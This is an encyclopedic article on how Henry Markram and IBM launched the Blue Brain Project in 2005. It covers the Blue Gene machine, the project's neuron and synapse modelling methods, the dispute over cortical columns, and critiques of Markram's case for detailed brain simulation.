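# The founding of the Blue Brain Project by Henry Markram and IBM in 2005

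## How did Henry Markram and IBM come to launch the Blue Brain Project?

The Blue Brain Project was a research programme that built detailed computer models of brain tissue from 2005 to 2024 at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a technical university in Switzerland. EPFL and IBM announced it on 6 June 2005. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist and the founder of EPFL's Brain Mind Institute, would lead the work. The simulations would run on a Blue Gene supercomputer, then a new IBM design.

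Markram and IBM aimed to model the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which is involved in perception, memory and, in humans, language and reasoning. They hoped that a working model would help explain how the brain perceives and remembers, and how faults in its circuits might cause autism, schizophrenia or depression. They planned to start with a very small piece of rat tissue and later extend the model to the whole brain.

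### Neurons, columns and patch-clamp recording

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical signals. Its dendrites, which branch like a tree around the cell body, collect signals from other neurons. Its axon, a thin fibre that can also branch many times, carries the neuron's own signal away. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another neuron, usually on a dendrite. A signal arriving there releases a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. If enough increases happen close together, the receiving neuron fires, which means its voltage jumps for about a millisecond and the jump travels along its axon to the next synapses.

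Ion channels produce that jump. They are proteins in the cell's membrane that open and close to let charged atoms through. Neurons differ in which channels they have and where, and this is a large part of why some types fire in bursts and others at a steady rate.

A neocortical column is a cylinder of tissue that runs through all six layers of the neocortex. It is about 0.5 mm wide and, in rats, contains about 10,000 neurons. Markram treated the column as the repeating unit of the neocortex, though neuroscientists dispute whether it works as a unit.

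Patch-clamp recording measures a single neuron's electrical activity through a fine glass pipette, which an experimenter presses against the cell until the glass seals to the membrane. Bert Sakmann, a German physiologist, shared the 1991 Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine with Erwin Neher for developing the technique.

### What Markram brought

Lehrer (2008) recounted in *Out of the Blue*, a magazine profile of the project, that Markram learned the technique from Sakmann. Born in South Africa, Markram took a doctorate at the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 1991 and later joined Sakmann's laboratory in Heidelberg. Working with colleagues on pairs of connected neurons, the two reported in 1997 that the connection grew stronger or weaker depending on which cell fired first, and that differences of a few milliseconds decided the outcome. Markram then ran a group at the Weizmann Institute and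 moved to Lausanne in 2002.

Experiments of this kind need a pipette on each of several cells at once. A single pipette shows how a neuron responds to current, but not how it affects other cells. With pipettes on two or more neighbouring cells, the experimenter can make one fire and watch for a response in the others. Repeating this many times shows how large the response is, how often the synapse fails to transmit, and whether the connection weakens or strengthens with use. The experimenter can then stain the same cells and trace their branches under a microscope to match the electrical measurements to each cell's shape.

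Lehrer presented recording from several neurons at once as Markram's own innovation. Markram's account was more modest. In the article that set out the project's plan, Markram (2006), in *The blue brain project*, credited the British neuroscientist Alexandra Thomson with the first paired recordings in the neocortex. He described his laboratory's part as developing the multi-neuron version of the method and applying it on a large scale. Over about ten years the group recorded from thousands of neurons and their connections. Most came from the somatosensory cortex, the area that handles touch, of rats 14 to 16 days old. The area is easy to reach, neurons are easiest to see in slices from animals of that age, and many other laboratories had settled on the same tissue after Sakmann's early studies. (The New Scientist report of the launch, Graham-Rowe (2005), in *Mission to build a simulated brain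 begins*, had the slices coming from mice, which does not match Markram's article.)

By 2005, Markram, unlike most modellers, had a large set of measurements from one kind of tissue at one age, with shape and electrical behaviour recorded from the same cells. He told Graham-Rowe that it was the world's largest database of neurons both recorded and stained. EPFL's biography of Markram describes these databases as the starting point of the Blue Brain Project. Markram acknowledged in 2006 that they had gaps, but he judged them good enough to begin building.

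### The approach to IBM

IBM started the Blue Gene programme in 1999 to study how proteins fold, a calculation far too large for the computers of the day. Markram heard of it the next year from Philip Goodman, who developed the NeoCortical Simulator, a program for simulating large networks of neurons. Markram thanked Goodman in the acknowledgements of his 2006 article for introducing him to Blue Gene and for his long-standing support of the reconstruction work.

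Markram first approached IBM soon afterwards, without success. Writing in June 2005, Port (2005), in BusinessWeek's *Blue Brain: Illuminating the Mind*, dated the approach to five years earlier, just after IBM had unveiled the Blue Gene programme. Boston University's *Mind over matter* quotes Markram as saying in a lecture there in May 2006 that he had gone to IBM "five years ago, but it was too early", which would mean 2001. The difference matters little, since both are round numbers and IBM at that time had a research programme but no Blue Gene to sell.

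Markram went back "a year and a half" before the Boston lecture, so around the end of 2004. By then, IBM had spent five years and more than $100 million on the design, a Blue Gene/L system had just become the fastest computer in the world, and customers could buy a smaller version starting at $1.5 million, according to Internet News' *IBM's Blue Gene Supercomputer is For Sale*. Markram said in Boston that he went back because IBM now had a machine with enough processors. The plan was for each processor to simulate one or two neurons, so a column of 10,000 neurons required several thousand processors.

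Charles Peck, who led the project on IBM's side, gave Graham-Rowe much the same reason for the timing, saying that the biological data and the computing resources had converged. In Port's article, Peck recalled that Markram had wanted to take up computer simulation before the first contact with IBM.

François Avellan, who headed the EPFL committee overseeing the purchase, however, said in Swissinfo's *Campus welcomes arrival of Blue Gene* that "IBM came to us with their prototype" and that the main motive was a wish to work with IBM in the life sciences. Both accounts may be right. Markram could have pressed the scientific idea on IBM's researchers while IBM offered the machine to the university as a whole. EPFL also used the machine for purposes other than neuroscience, which fits this reading.

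### The agreement and its cost

EPFL and IBM signed the agreement for a Blue Gene on the Lausanne campus in June 2005, according to the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*. EPFL acquired the machine, and Markram thanked the university's administration for acquiring it and IBM for making a prototype available. Some press coverage made the arrangement sound like a loan or a gift. TechNewsWorld's *IBM, Researchers Team Up for Brain Research Project*, for example, said IBM was giving EPFL "access" to a supercomputer. Tech Monitor reported that EPFL also had an option on two more racks, the refrigerator-sized cabinets that make up a Blue Gene.

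IBM also contributed people, including Peck, its program director of neural computing research, who worked from the company's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. Tilak Agerwala, a vice president at IBM Research, told TechNewsWorld that IBM's staff would work "hand in hand" with EPFL on the science and that both partners would hold rights to the results. The project gave IBM a demanding test of a new design at a time when the company was trying to sell more computing to medical researchers. Markram hinted to Port that the work might lead to new kinds of brain-like circuits, but Agerwala said it was much too early to know whether anyone should build computers that way.

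Swissinfo reported that about half of the machine's capacity was for brain research. The rest was for other work at EPFL, including fluid dynamics, plasma physics and molecular simulation. IBM's Zurich laboratory received some time for semiconductor research, and other EPFL scientists planned to study the protein folding involved in mad cow disease. Markram intended to use the whole machine to simulate a single column, so the users presumably took turns rather than dividing up the racks.

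What EPFL paid is unknown, because neither partner disclosed the terms. The published prices give only an upper range:

- According to *IBM sells Blue Gene for brain research* (2005), IBM charged about $2 million per rack, or $8 million for EPFL's four.
- Tech Monitor, citing Agerwala, gave a list price of about $2.5 million per rack, or $10 million.
- Agerwala told TechNewsWorld that a "full-size" Blue Gene cost $10 million to $11 million to build. The largest configuration had 64 racks, so this figure makes sense only for a machine of about EPFL's size.
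- Swissinfo gave a reference price of 10 million Swiss francs, then about $8 million, and added that EPFL's deal with IBM made the machine far cheaper than that.

Avellan said the discount came with some risk because working with a prototype "involves some difficulties". The partners did not put a value on IBM researchers' time either. Markram's acknowledgements also list the US Office of Naval Research as a supporter, again without an amount, so the total cost of the founding phase and how the partners divided it cannot be determined.

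### The machine

IBM designed Blue Gene/L around a very large number of slow processors, which used little power and fit closely together. Most supercomputers of the time used fewer, faster processors. Each chip held two 700 MHz processors and, with its memory, formed a "node". Each rack held 1,024 nodes, so EPFL's four racks had 4,096 nodes and 8,192 processors. Some reports give lower numbers because their writers confused nodes with processors or miscounted the chips.

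Published figures for the machine's speed also differ slightly, but only because of rounding. Engineers measure speed in floating-point operations per second, which are additions or multiplications of numbers with decimals. One chip could perform eight of these per clock cycle at best, so:

- 8 operations × 700 million cycles = 5.6 billion operations per second per node
- 5.6 billion × 4,096 nodes = 22.94 trillion per second, or 22.94 teraflops

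Sources give slightly different speeds for the four-rack machine. Markram gave 22.4 teraflops, based on 5.6 per rack. IBM's announcement gave 22.8, which is four times 5.7. TOP500's *June 2005* (2005), the ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists the unrounded figure of 22.94, or about 5.73 per rack.

All of these are theoretical peaks. The Lausanne machine reached 18.2 teraflops on TOP500's standard test, which has the computer solve a large system of equations. That put it ninth in the world, tied with an identical Blue Gene at a biology research centre in Japan. The leader, another Blue Gene/L at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was more than seven times as fast. Tech Monitor reported that EPFL's machine had about ten times the peak computing power of the university's previous cluster. It drew 89 kilowatts. The project replaced it in June 2009 with a newer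 model that had twice as many processors.

### When the project began

Sources disagree on when the project began. Some encyclopedia entries give May 2005, news organisations reported the launch on 6 June, and Markram wrote that the Brain Mind Institute and IBM launched it on 1 July.

Port's article, written before July, gives 1 July as the day the computer in Lausanne was due to "wake up". It therefore seems likely that the partners announced the project on 6 June and that work on the machine began on 1 July. The May date is harder to explain, since the project's own timeline puts the signing in June, but it may reflect preparations before the agreement.

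### What the public heard

Press coverage presented the project to many readers as a plan to simulate the human brain. Graham-Rowe began by describing a simulation of "the entire human brain, right down to the molecular level". Scientific American's *Big Blue's Neocortex* called the project "IBM's human brain model".

The first task was much smaller, a model of one column from a two-week-old rat. Markram described it as a cellular-level model, made up of neurons, ion channels and synapses, and distinguished it from a genetic or molecular model. Some reports made the limited scope clear. Discover's *Big Blue to Build a Brain* began with the rat column and its 10,000 cells, and Markram told Computing's *Scientists to create digital copy of brain* that the whole machine would become "one tiny little column". Later in his article, Graham-Rowe also explained that columns came first, with a molecular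 model and a complete neocortex to follow in a second phase.

So the grand claims reflected a real ambition, but the partners did not yet have the means to achieve it. Peck estimated for Tech Monitor that simulating a whole human brain might take 100 to 1,000 petaflops, roughly 4,000 to 44,000 times the peak speed of the machine that EPFL was buying. He hoped to reduce the computing power needed by finding simpler equations that would still describe a column accurately. IBM was still using the looser description in November 2008, when it published a customer case study whose headline credited EPFL with building a "functional model of the human brain".

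The coverage also exaggerated the project's lead over earlier work. Port wrote that a model of 10,000 neurons would be 1,000 times larger than any similar one. But the American neuroscientist Roger Traub and colleagues had published a model with 3,650 detailed neurons that same year, which Markram cited as the state of the art. The planned column would have a little under three times as many neurons.

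Outside scientists were divided. Gordon Shepherd, a neurobiologist at Yale, told Scientific American that nobody had attempted a realistic model with so many circuit elements. Jeffrey Potts of the University of Missouri thought such simulations were useful for testing hypotheses but no replacement for work on living animals. Lehrer reported that harsher critics had called the project a waste of money and talent, and that the computational neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski had predicted its failure. Markram recalled in Boston that people had dismissed the plan as "complete B.S." By his account, they were dismissing the eventual replica of the human brain, and he told the same audience that the project was starting small, with a rat.

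## What did the project set out to build, and how?

Markram called the first model the Blue Column. In the 2006 article, he described it as about 10,000 neurons in a cylinder 0.5 mm wide and 1.5 mm high, the size of a neocortical column in the somatosensory cortex of a two-week-old rat. It would have between 10 and 50 million synapses, or 1,000 to 5,000 per neuron.

Layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 would each contain about 2,000 neurons and layer 5 about 1,500, which leaves around 500 for layer 1. At least three-quarters of all the neurons would be pyramidal neurons, which excite other cells and have long, heavily branched dendrites. Layer 4 would also have spiny stellate cells, which are smaller excitatory neurons. Most of the rest would be interneurons, which mainly inhibit their neighbours. Markram planned for more than 30 types of interneuron, distinguished by shape and electrical behaviour.

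### Why a two-week-old rat?

Markram's choice of animal depended largely on what experimenters had already measured or could measure. He thought the cat's visual cortex was probably the best understood region of any brain, but researchers lacked measurements of its synaptic connections and ion channels. Cats and primates were poor candidates because getting such measurements would have taken an immense number of brain-slice experiments. Mice offered better molecular tools, and Markram wrote that they might have been the best species to begin with. But mouse neurons are so small that experimenters could not make detailed recordings from their dendrites. The project needed these recordings because a pyramidal neuron's dendrites have their own ion channels and can amplify a signal as well as pass it on.

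Markram wanted to model a sensory area of the rat neocortex. Sensory areas have a prominent layer 4, which receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the project would need that input when comparing the model with recordings from live animals. The visual cortex was probably too undeveloped at two weeks, about the age when rats open their eyes, so the remaining options were the areas for touch and hearing. Markram also wanted to avoid a very specialised area, since the results might not apply elsewhere in the neocortex.

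Markram liked the age because neurons are easier to see in young tissue and because a young column could serve as a simple template. Researchers could "mature" it to study development, "transform" it into the columns of other regions, or "evolve" it into those of other species. This plan depends on columns being much alike everywhere. To support that assumption, Markram cited a single article from 2002, which he had co-written.

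### How the project modelled a neuron

Voltage varies across a neuron. A signal that arrives far out on a dendrite weakens and spreads out in time on its way to the cell body, so its effect depends on where it arrived. In 1959 Wilfrid Rall published a mathematical description of this, now called cable theory, which treats each branch as a leaky electrical cable. Markram wrote that other neuroscientists fiercely resisted it because they saw no need for such complexity.

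To use the theory on a computer, modellers divide the neuron into compartments, segments short enough to have roughly the same voltage throughout. *Cable Equation*, a page of the Blue Brain Project's software documentation, describes the result as an electrical circuit in which resistors connect points along the neuron.

Each compartment also needs ion channels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard model of how these channels work in 1952. They showed that two types of channel, one for sodium and one for potassium, are enough to make a neuron fire. In their equations, the voltage determines how fast the channels open and close, and the current through the open channels changes the voltage.

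The project ran its neurons in NEURON, a program for simulating electrical and chemical signals that Hines and Carnevale (1997), in *The NEURON Simulation Environment*, describe in detail. *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware* gives the program's voltage equation for one piece of a neuron. With the synapses in a separate term, as in Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *CoreNEURON*, the equation for one compartment is:

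C × dV/dt = Σₙ (Vₙ − V) / Rₙ − I − S

- V is the voltage across the compartment's membrane, t is time, and dV/dt is how fast the voltage is changing.
- C is the membrane's capacitance, the amount of charge it takes to change the voltage by one unit. A compartment with more membrane has a larger C.
- Vₙ is the voltage in a neighbouring compartment n, and Rₙ is the electrical resistance between the two. Σₙ means adding up the currents from all the neighbours. There are usually two, and more where the neuron branches.
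- I is the total current flowing out of the cell through the compartment's ion channels.
- S is the total current flowing out through its synapses.

So current enters from neighbours at a higher voltage and leaves through the membrane, and any difference between the two raises or lowers V.

Each type of channel contributes g × (V − E) to I, where g is the channels' conductance, which grows as more of them open, and E is the voltage at which their current would stop. *Dimensions of control for subthreshold oscillations and spontaneous firing in dopamine neurons*, which uses the same kind of model, sets E at +50 millivolts for sodium and about −105 for potassium. If sodium channels open in a neuron at −70 millivolts, V − E is −120 millivolts, so the outward current is negative. Charge flows in and the voltage rises. Potassium channels bring the voltage back down. Synapses follow the same formula,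 except that their conductance changes when a signal arrives.

Because each compartment's voltage depends on its neighbours, NEURON solves for all of a neuron's compartments together at every time step. It then updates the channels and synapses and checks whether the neuron has fired. Kumbhar and colleagues note that a branching neuron takes no more arithmetic than an unbranched cable with the same number of compartments.

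Markram wrote that the software could handle up to 10,000 compartments per neuron, but the project used far fewer. In *Reverse-Engineering the Brain*, slides from about 2008, Markram and Schürmann give about 350 per neuron, each with about 20 types of channel. Roger Traub's earlier model had less than a third as many compartments, about 100 per neuron. The whole Blue Brain column had 3.5 million compartments, and recording one value from each produced 140 gigabytes of data per simulated second.

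### Synapses that change with use

When a neuron fires several times in quick succession, some synapses produce smaller and smaller responses, while others produce larger ones. The project represented these changes with a model that Markram had developed in the 1990s with the theoretical neuroscientist Misha Tsodyks.

In the Tsodyks–Markram model, each synapse has a limited supply of transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across. Every time the sending neuron fires, the synapse releases a fraction of what is left, and the supply then gradually recovers. If a synapse releases half its supply each time and the neuron fires too fast for any recovery, the first response uses 50% of the original supply, the second 25% and the third 12.5%, so the synapse weakens.

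Firing can also temporarily increase the fraction that the synapse releases next time. If that fraction starts small and the supply recovers quickly, successive responses grow at first. Three numbers therefore account for much of a synapse's behaviour: the initial fraction, how long the supply takes to recover, and how long the increase in the fraction takes to fade. Experimenters can estimate all three from recordings of connected pairs of neurons.

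These changes fade within seconds. Markram also planned to include rules for longer-lasting changes, which neuroscientists associate with learning, but the article did not specify them.

### From recorded cells to a working circuit

The project began with the shapes of real neurons. Slicing the brain cuts off some of a neuron's branches, and tracing the cell can introduce errors, so the first step was to repair each shape. The software then calculated statistics for each anatomical class and used them to create as many variants as the column needed. Markram called this cloning, although the copies were meant to differ. Most of the column's neurons would therefore have plausible shapes that nobody had observed.

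Next, the project gave each model neuron its ion channels. Measurements of gene activity in single cells suggested which channels each type of neuron had, but not exactly how many or where. A fitting program adjusted these values until the model neuron responded to current much as the recorded neurons did. It also added small variations so that no two neurons would behave identically.

Markram estimated that this fitting would ordinarily take about 10,000 days for the column, or one day per neuron, and that Blue Gene could do it in one day. If he meant one day per neuron on a single processor, the figures nearly agree, since Blue Gene's 8,192 processors would need about 1.2 days. Markram and Schürmann reported that a typical fitting job in practice used 2,048 processors. At the same processing time per neuron, fitting the column would then take about five days, which is consistent with their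 statement that the project could repeat the entire building process within a week.

A program called BlueBuilder then placed the neurons in their layers, following a "recipe" of how many of each type belonged where. The next step was to find every point where an axon touched a dendrite. The software shifted and rotated the neurons until the pattern of touches matched statistics from experiments. Markram wrote that this took much more computation than simulating the finished column.

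Two neurons can touch without forming a synapse, so the software turned only some touches into synapses. It selected pairs of neurons according to how often experimenters had found connections between cells of those types, kept the touches between those pairs as synapses, and discarded the others. It then gave each synapse the strength and short-term behaviour typical of its class, and calculated the signal's travel time from the distance along the axon.

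This step needed more data than anyone had. Markram's scheme required connection statistics between any two types of neuron. The 2008 slides list about 340 types, which makes about 115,600 combinations of sending and receiving type. His laboratory had recorded from thousands of neurons, so it cannot have measured more than a small share of these combinations. The slides list only 18 types of synapse, which suggests the project assigned the same properties to many combinations.

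In a 2007 conference abstract, Markram and colleagues described a system for checking the results. At each stage, software compared the model with experimental data and produced a score, which was meant to show where the model needed more work or more measurements. These scores are a stronger test when they use measurements that weren't used to build the model. If the software moves neurons around until their touches match a set of measurements, for example, a good match with those measurements is only weak evidence that the model is right.

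### Running the column on Blue Gene

Finally, the project loaded the circuit into NEURON and distributed its neurons among the processors. When a neuron fired, its processor sent messages to the processors simulating the receiving neurons, timed to match the delay along the axon. Markram described this as turning processors into neurons and the communication between them into axons.

The comparison is only approximate. Markram wrote of one neuron per processor, but there were 10,000 neurons and only 8,192 processors, so at least some processors had to simulate more than one. Processors with more work would tend to slow down the others, because all of them have to exchange signals at regular intervals.

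Markram also wrote that each processor could take up to ten neurons, allowing simulations of as many as 100,000 neurons. Ten neurons on each of the 8,192 processors comes to 81,920, so he rounded up.

There were two versions of the simulation software. For the first, Michael Hines, NEURON's original developer, adapted the program to run across many processors. The second used NEURON for the individual cells and code from Philip Goodman's NeoCortical Simulator to handle communication. Markram intended to use this version to place a detailed column inside a simpler model of the whole brain.

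### Is the column a real unit?

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed the column in the 1950s after recording from the touch area of the cortex in cats. Haueis recounts in *The life of the cortical column* (2016) that when Mountcastle lowered an electrode straight down through the layers, nearly all the cells he recorded responded to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. When he inserted it at an angle, the responses changed along the way. From this he inferred that columns were at most 0.5 mm wide.

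Mountcastle could not find matching boundaries in the tissue. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) reports that the problem has persisted despite better methods and discusses whether researchers should stop using the term.

In 2005, the year the project began, the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams went further and argued that the column "may have no function". Haueis writes that they based this on conflicting evidence, inconsistent use of the term and comparisons between species. Adams and Horton (2006), in *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, note that some squirrel monkeys have columns of cells that favour one eye, while others do not. *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network* reports that researchers have also found no difference in sharpness of vision between animals with and without columns. It proposes that columns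 make a network less sensitive to noise, but also points out that rodents lack visual columns of this kind, which is a difficulty for a project that took the rat as its template.

The neuroanatomist Pasko Rakic made a different objection in 2008. In *Confusing cortical columns*, he accepted that the neocortex is organised in columns but said that the structures researchers call columns differ greatly in size, cell types and function. On this view, neuroscientists can study columns but should not assume they are all versions of one basic circuit.

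Markram's working definition avoided some of these difficulties. He set the column's dimensions by how far the dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons spread. This definition is anatomical, so the cells inside the column need not share a function. He also argued that a circuit must reach a certain size to give a neuron a realistic set of inputs. A model of that much tissue could be useful even if the column is not a real unit of the rat's brain.

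The definition still leaves the problem of where to cut, because the neocortex is a continuous sheet. A layer 5 neuron at the edge of the cylinder would have about half its dendrites outside, so it would lose many of its normal inputs in the model.

Markram's own statements about the column varied. In a 2008 conference abstract, he and his colleague Sean Hill called it the "basic functional unit" of the cortex and said its basic structure was the same "from mouse to man". In *Fixing the location and dimensions of functional neocortical columns*, published in the HFSP Journal the same year, Markram was much less certain. He wrote that it was still unclear what shaped functional columns, and asked whether they had fixed locations or formed dynamically, perhaps overlapping in the same tissue. If they form dynamically, a fixed cylinder is a convenient sample of the neocortex, and copying it many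 times might not reproduce how the neocortex is organised. This question affected the project's plans for larger models but not its first model.

### The planned second phase

Markram told Computerwoche that the project would adapt the first column to other brain regions and species, then replicate the results to build whole neocortices. Under the plan in the 2006 article, outside researchers around the world would do much of this work. In the second phase, the project would release its software and provide a framework, based on three-dimensional brain atlases, with "slots" where these researchers would insert the circuits they built for different regions.

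The circuits could vary in detail. Where little was known about a region, researchers could use point neurons, which represent each cell as a single unit without branches. Where they knew more, they could add detail down to individual molecules. Markram also planned frameworks for different species and ages, and a web service through which people could run and watch simulations on Blue Gene. He wanted to link the models to databases from the Human Brain Project, a US neuroinformatics programme unrelated to the European project that took the same name in 2013.

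In a September 2008 conference abstract, Markram described the next phase as adding detail down to the molecular level and expanding the project's own facility to support whole-brain simulations. The abstract did not mention outside researchers building the other brain regions.

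## Why did Markram think a detailed simulation would explain the brain?

Markram began from the idea that things made of many parts have properties that nobody could discover by studying the parts alone. In the 2006 article, he wrote that atoms combine into molecules, which have properties that no atom has. DNA molecules form genes, genes produce proteins, proteins make up cells, and cells make up brain regions, and he thought each of these differed in quality from what it was made of. He suspected that the brain might add a further level, in which the activity of many neurons forms short-lived electrical patterns, "dynamic electrical 'molecules'", that represent the animal and its world.

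Markram also argued that a century of experiments had produced more knowledge than any one researcher could manage. Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* later quoted him as saying that brain researchers published 60,000 papers a year, each about "their one little corner". A model could bring these findings together, and he expected detailed models to become the final form of neuroscience's databases.

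He also argued that researchers did not need complete data to start. Building a model would show them which measurements were missing, and they could use it to estimate how a new finding affected everything else. He concluded that the time was right to build the brain from its parts, and that doing so would help explain how it works and why it fails. The Bulletin's *Bringing a virtual brain to life* quotes him as saying, "If I build in enough biological detail, it would behave like a real brain."

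Many of Markram's best-known remarks on these subjects come from Lehrer's 2008 profile in Seed magazine. They call for some caution because in 2012 the journalist Michael Moynihan found that Lehrer had invented Bob Dylan quotations in a book. Lehrer admitted it and resigned from The New Yorker. Markram's own writing and other interviews support several of the Seed quotations, but some have no known second source.

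### Where the argument is strong

Markram had good examples of calculations that revealed what parts produce together, when measuring each part separately had not. Hodgkin and Huxley had done this for ion channels, and Rall for a neuron's branches.

There is also some evidence that building a model exposes gaps in the data. According to Lehrer, the team first tried to use published measurements of ion channels, but the experiments used inconsistent methods and often contradicted one another. The team therefore engineered hamster ovary cells that each carried one type of channel, and a robot made patch-clamp recordings from them day and night. The robot succeeded on about half its attempts and collected about ten times as much data as an efficient technician.

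This episode supports Markram's claim that modelling can guide experiments, but it weakens his argument that the existing data were valuable. "We're sitting on a hundred years of data," he told Lovgren (2005) in *Supercomputing Project Aims to Simulate Human Brain*, adding that if the data were worth nothing, scientists should question what they had been doing all that time. For ion channels, at least, the team could not use much of what others had published.

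A simulation also allows experiments that nobody can do on living tissue. Researchers can remove one type of ion channel from every neuron, leave everything else unchanged and run the same second of activity again. Markram wanted to do this systematically, to learn what each type of channel and neuron contributes and why the brain needs so many.

The Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*, written in the early 2020s, compares the approach to the investigation of the space shuttle Columbia, which engineers reconstructed digitally down to the last screw to work out how it had crashed. The engineers had plans of the shuttle and knew what its parts were for, but neuroscientists have no such plans of the brain.

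### How much detail is enough?

The argument works only if the model includes everything that matters. A modeller may know that parts can produce new properties together and still not know which parts to include.

Markram had already accepted that some detail could be left out. He ruled out simulating individual atoms because the most powerful computers needed days to simulate a microsecond of protein folding. Models of molecules or cells, he wrote, could "capture lower-level processes" without simulating them directly. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much detail to include. If one equation can represent thousands of channel molecules, perhaps a simpler equation can represent a whole neuron. Or the chemistry inside the cell perhaps matters so much that even a compartment with 20 types of channel is too simple. The first column also lacked blood vessels and glia, the brain's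 other main type of cell. Markram planned to add both later.

Markram had the data and a fast enough computer to model neurons at the level of ion channels and compartments, but in 2006 he did not show that this was the right level of detail. Comparing the model with real tissue could reveal that something was missing, but not necessarily what.

Markram later made a bolder claim about missing data. In *The Man Who Builds Brains*, an interview from about 2011, he told Kushner that after researchers put in a few percent of the biology, "it starts to unravel the rest", because everything in biology is related to everything else. Such relationships do exist; for example, the shapes of two neurons limit where they can form synapses. But experiments have to establish how much researchers can infer from these relationships, and Markram's plan depended on their being able to infer a great deal.

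### The case against simpler models

Many modellers use point neurons, which typically add up their inputs and fire when the total is high enough. Markram called networks of point neurons "a powerful exploratory tool" but thought they were too unrealistic to support firm conclusions about biology. *Computer scientists to copy brain of a mammal* (2005) quotes him as saying that simulating the brain with artificial neural networks "is not our goal."

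Markram objected mainly to how modellers judge success. They often choose a function, such as recognising objects, and adjust a network until it performs well. But, as Markram wrote, "there are always many ways to engineer a function". An abacus and an electronic calculator both add correctly, so you can't tell from a correct sum which one produced it. Similarly, a network that recognises objects may do so quite differently from the brain. Lehrer quotes Markram as saying that if you ask a hundred computational neuroscientists for a functional model, you get a hundred different answers.

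Markram was right that a model's good performance alone does not reveal how the brain does a task. But modellers can also use other evidence, for example by checking whether the units in their network respond like recorded neurons and rejecting designs that fail.

The objection also applies to Blue Brain, because different combinations of ion channels may make a model neuron behave like a recorded one. Extra detail narrows down the possible designs only if someone has measured it.

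In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung writes that a simple "weighted voting model" approximates many neurons well but can fail badly for some. In this model, a neuron counts some inputs more heavily than others.

Blue Brain's later work gives evidence both for and against the need for detail. The project's FAQ describes Neuron_Reduce, a tool developed with scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem that simplifies detailed neuron models. The simplified neurons turn inputs into outputs in the same way but take much less time to simulate. Much of the detail is therefore unnecessary for reproducing that behavior, although researchers needed the detailed neurons to find out what they could safely remove.

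Markram also wanted to simulate the branches because of a theory he proposed in 2005. Dendritic object theory, as he called it, holds that the brain represents things through three-dimensional patterns of voltage across dendrites, and that neurons fire mainly to maintain these patterns. If he was right, a model that reproduced only the firing would miss the most important part, and a point neuron, which has no dendrites, could not represent anything in this way. He told Kushner that the idea was "like a Copernican revolution", but in the 2006 article he cited only his own conference abstract for it. The case for simulating every branch is weaker on the more common view that neurons represent information by when and how often they fire.

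### Is a copy an explanation?

Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, thinks people who try to build a full copy misunderstand what models are for. In Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures*, she said a model should be "a simplified version that reveals general principles". Nobody can measure everything in a brain, so modellers have to estimate or invent many details. They end up with something "as complex as the biological system, but wrong". Marder was speaking years later about much larger plans, but her objection also applies to the column.

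Hodgkin and Huxley's work supports both her view and Markram's. Their model has only a few equations, and a student can follow how each one contributes, which is partly why the model explains a neuron's firing. A perfect copy of a column might fire exactly like the original without anyone understanding why.

Lehrer quotes Markram as saying that the big breakthroughs in physics, from Copernicus to Einstein, came from conceptual models. This example does not help his case much, because Copernicus and Einstein explained a great deal with a few principles, which is closer to what Marder recommends than to a simulation of 10,000 neurons.

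Markram's best reply is that a simulated column is much easier to study than a real one. Researchers can read the voltage anywhere in it, change any part and repeat the experiment as often as they like. He also wanted analysis to continue, writing in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* that scientists must "build as well as dissect". A detailed model could therefore help researchers find simpler theories. They would still have to think of those theories themselves, and in 2006 Markram wrote little about how, beyond systematically varying the model's parts.

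### Deep Blue and artificial intelligence

In the 2006 article, Markram discussed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could consider 200 million positions per second, compared with two or three for Kasparov. It also had a large collection of opening moves and a complete analysis of endgames. Markram said it worked by applying if–then rules very quickly.

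He called this "linear intelligence", because the quality of the operation stays much the same throughout, however complex it becomes. He suggested that artificial intelligence, robotics and even the most advanced computational neuroscience might all be of this type. In his view, learning algorithms only help a system acquire more rules. In Blue Brain, by contrast, processors would act like neurons, "allowing a fundamentally different form of intelligence to emerge".

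This contrast is weak. Blue Gene also follows instructions, and NEURON repeats the same kind of calculation for every compartment at every time step, so if repeating simple operations makes a system "linear", Blue Brain is linear too. If what matters is the patterns that arise from those operations, artificial neural networks can have them as well. Later networks of very simple units have learned to do many things that nobody programmed into them as rules.

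Yet when Markram and IBM announced the project on 6 June 2005, they denied that they were trying to create artificial intelligence and stressed that the project would provide a way to study how neurons interact. Softpedia's *To simulate human brain* (2005) repeated the denial the next day in nearly the same words as the launch-day coverage. On 20 July, Lovgren quoted Markram in National Geographic News as saying that he was not building "some magical artificial intelligence device" but finding out how the brain works.

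The denial and the 2006 article are compatible if Markram meant that the project would study intelligence, not build it as a product. He wrote that the project's ultimate aim was to study how biological intelligence emerges. However, the potential benefits he listed included a possible product, circuit designs that industry could put on chips for "intelligence devices".

### Illness, drugs and the genome comparison

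Markram hoped to find the circuit faults behind psychiatric illness by changing one feature of the model at a time and seeing which changes did the most damage. The resulting list would suggest causes of disease and targets for treatment. In 2006 he wrote that no other existing approach could produce one.

He also expected simulations to save time and money. He told Port that some laboratory experiments took up to three years and cost $1 million, and that Blue Brain would do the same work in "days, maybe seconds". Drug companies could use it to look for treatments for Parkinson's disease. In the later Kushner interview, he said that simulations could cut the cost of drug discovery by 70 or 80 percent, but he did not explain how he arrived at this figure.

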